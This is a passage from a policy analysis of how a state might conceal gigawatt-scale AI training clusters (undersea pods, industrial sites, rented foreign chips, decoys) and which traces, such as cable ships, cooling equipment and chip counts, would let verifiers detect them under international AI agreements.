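Teague and colleagues calculate that a 150 MW cluster would warm almost still water by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C if only the top ten metres mix. A current 40 times as fast would dilute the heat and reduce the 0.7°C rise to less than 0.02°C. Sea temperature naturally varies by 0.3–0.5°C even in fairly stable waters, so a thermal satellite would probably miss the cluster in most open coastal water.

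Warm water released at the surface is easier to see. Satellites have tracked the plume from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant, which generates about 5,900 MW, up to 100 km from its outlet. This is encouraging, but the plant probably releases about 12 times as much heat as a gigawatt data center, so it doesn't prove that a data center's plume would be visible.

Maintenance is a bigger obstacle to undersea training than cooling. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. On land, technicians can often fix a faulty optical connection by unplugging and cleaning it, but they can't reach one inside a sealed pod. Microsoft's underwater test had about an eighth of the server failures expected on land,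 but it used no GPUs, so it isn't good evidence of how reliable a training cluster would be.

Building the site would also attract attention. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables such a cluster needs. Analysts can track these ships by satellite and watch the shipyards that could make the pods. The power cable must come ashore, where a connection of 150–200 MW needs a substation.

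Listening for the pods is less promising. Their transformers would hum, but Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor would have to be within 5–20 km to detect the hum, and ships and wind farms make similar sounds. They conclude that it is much harder to hide a cluster on the seabed than in a mine or a factory. That seems right, especially since the largest operating load they report is only 2.3 MW.

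### Data centers inside existing industry

An existing factory or power station already has a large electrical connection, so putting a data center there removes one of the best clues. Ordinary lorries can deliver the servers, and new workers attract little notice. Teague and colleagues regard this as the easiest kind of concealment, but they give little support for the claim because their analysis is about the sea.

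Cooling equipment is the main remaining sign that an industrial site has been converted to house a cluster. An aluminium smelter might free hundreds of megawatts by closing production lines, but it doesn't normally need rows of chillers. At SpaceXAI's first Colossus site, in the former Electrolux factory, such equipment made the conversion visible.

A power station offers better cover because it may already have cooling towers. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data center inside one as a way to evade energy monitoring. But the plant can't send the grid the electricity that the servers use. If a 1,000 MW plant kept running at full power while its deliveries fell by 200 MW, anyone who knew both its output and its deliveries would know that a large new user had appeared on site. Foreign analysts would rarely have both figures, so a power station could plausibly hide a cluster that uses hundreds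 of megawatts, though not one that needs more power than the plant generates.

### Computing capacity rented abroad

Renting chips abroad doesn't require hiding any buildings. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips abroad. A tenth of that capacity, running at 30% of its theoretical speed, could do 10²⁶ calculations in about 19 days.

Satellite images of China would not show a cluster abroad, and even a perfect analysis of the foreign site might not reveal who uses it, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a passage quoted by 404 Media. The finished model would also be easy to send to China. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second line can transmit in about four and a half hours.

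Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, distinguishes a secret cluster, which is a problem of detection, from a training run spread over several companies or countries, which is a problem of accounting and attribution. More satellite images would do little to solve the second problem, but contracts, payments and cloud companies' records could help solve it. Two of the eight proposals reviewed in *How to Catch a GPU* would require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

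Renting someone else's chips is risky for the tenant because the host government can demand records, and either that government or the cloud company can cut off access. Renting is therefore less suitable for a government planning a secret project than for a company that wants more computing power.

### Withheld statistics, inflated claims and decoys

Withholding electricity statistics has almost no downside for a government. It would remove the city-level figures in which a gigawatt load is easiest to notice, but the power lines and cooling equipment would still be visible. The grid company would also still have the data, and Wasil and colleagues note that a rival might obtain it through espionage. A government could also withhold commercial images, but only if it had influence over the satellite companies.

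Deception can also make a country's capacity look larger than it is. Inflated announcements are the easiest way to do this, and they are common for ordinary commercial reasons. Satellite images can reveal that a building is unfinished, as the Federation of American Scientists showed at Ajman, but they are less useful for revealing that a finished building has few servers.

No decoy AI data center seems to be on the public record. A convincing one would be expensive because it would need real cooling equipment and a real substation. At an assumed $10 million per megawatt, a 100 MW building would cost about $1 billion without chips. A working site would also need about $1.7 billion of chips (57,000 B200s at an assumed $30,000 each), so a decoy would save less than two-thirds of the total cost.

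The decoy would also have to give off heat to look busy. Running electric heaters at 100 MW for a year would cost about $44 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A government could afford this, but if it already had empty data centers, it would have little reason to build decoys when it could exaggerate how full those data centers were.

The ratings in the table are judgements about a cluster of roughly 1 GW, or an equivalent amount of rented capacity.

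| Countermeasure | Cost | Hides existence | Hides purpose | Best remaining evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty dispersed sites | moderate | partly | well | chip purchases, shared owner, data links |
| Underground site | high | partly | well | heat outlets, excavation, power supply |
| Undersea site | very high | well once built | well | cable ships, shipyards, shore substation |
| Existing industrial site | low to moderate | partly | well | new cooling, missing electricity |
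| Rented foreign chips | low | not the building | very well | contracts, payments, cloud records |
| Withheld statistics | very low | barely | barely | all physical evidence |

### The dispute over hidden clusters

Epoch AI argues that large data centers can be found because their massive chillers are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues in its appendix that tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret sites. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern clusters of very different sizes.

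In their appendix, Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s divided equally among 20 sites. Each site would need about 6 MW, the power used by 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide it. They are right that neither satellite images nor power use would reliably reveal a site that small. But their example has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A gigawatt cluster would need about 170 sites to keep each one at 6 MW. If it were divided among only 20, each would be large enough to recognise.

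Scher and Thiergart also favor tracking chips because most data centers don't contain AI chips, so monitoring buildings would waste effort and intrude on sensitive sites unrelated to AI. They add that fewer than 20 factories make the necessary chips, a manageable number for inspectors to start with. Dispersal doesn't weaken this approach, since a gigawatt cluster needs the same 555,000 chips whether it occupies one site or twenty.

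Chip tracking needs cooperation, because China makes many of its own chips and would have to admit inspectors to its factories. Without inspectors, outsiders rely on estimates that can be much less precise than those for known buildings. The top of ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips is seven times the bottom, while the top of Epoch AI's range for a site's power is about twice the bottom. Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips is therefore more convincing under an agreement with inspections than for a government monitoring a rival on its own. They also recommend monitoring data-center construction.

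Other studies of verification also give remote sensing a supporting role. Wasil and colleagues call national technical means a valuable starting point for detecting large sites, but warn that a state could disguise a data center as another energy-intensive facility or disperse it. They give no probability of detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to six main methods, which include national intelligence, staff interviews and devices attached to chips to monitor them.

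In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that methods needing no cooperation can show the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power, but are of limited use for learning what the computers do. To make their proposals robust, they also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many sites loses very little efficiency. This assumption is not evidence that such training works that well.

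For a government, deciding how much risk of a hidden cluster to accept is partly a political question. Daley compares it with Cold War negotiations over a ban on nuclear tests. Opponents of the ban emphasised that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, while supporters emphasised how hard this would be. The same dispute could arise over AI clusters, since someone can always propose another hiding place. To make the objection useful, they would have to state how large the hidden cluster could be, what it would cost and which traces would remain.

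Chip counts can help set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. According to the paper, further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That limit is loose because a million chips could form a cluster comparable to the largest known sites. It is more useful when combined with physical evidence. If 500,000 chips like those at Horinger were missing, they would need about 750 MW of IT power, so analysts would know how much cooling and electricity to look for even if they didn't know where.
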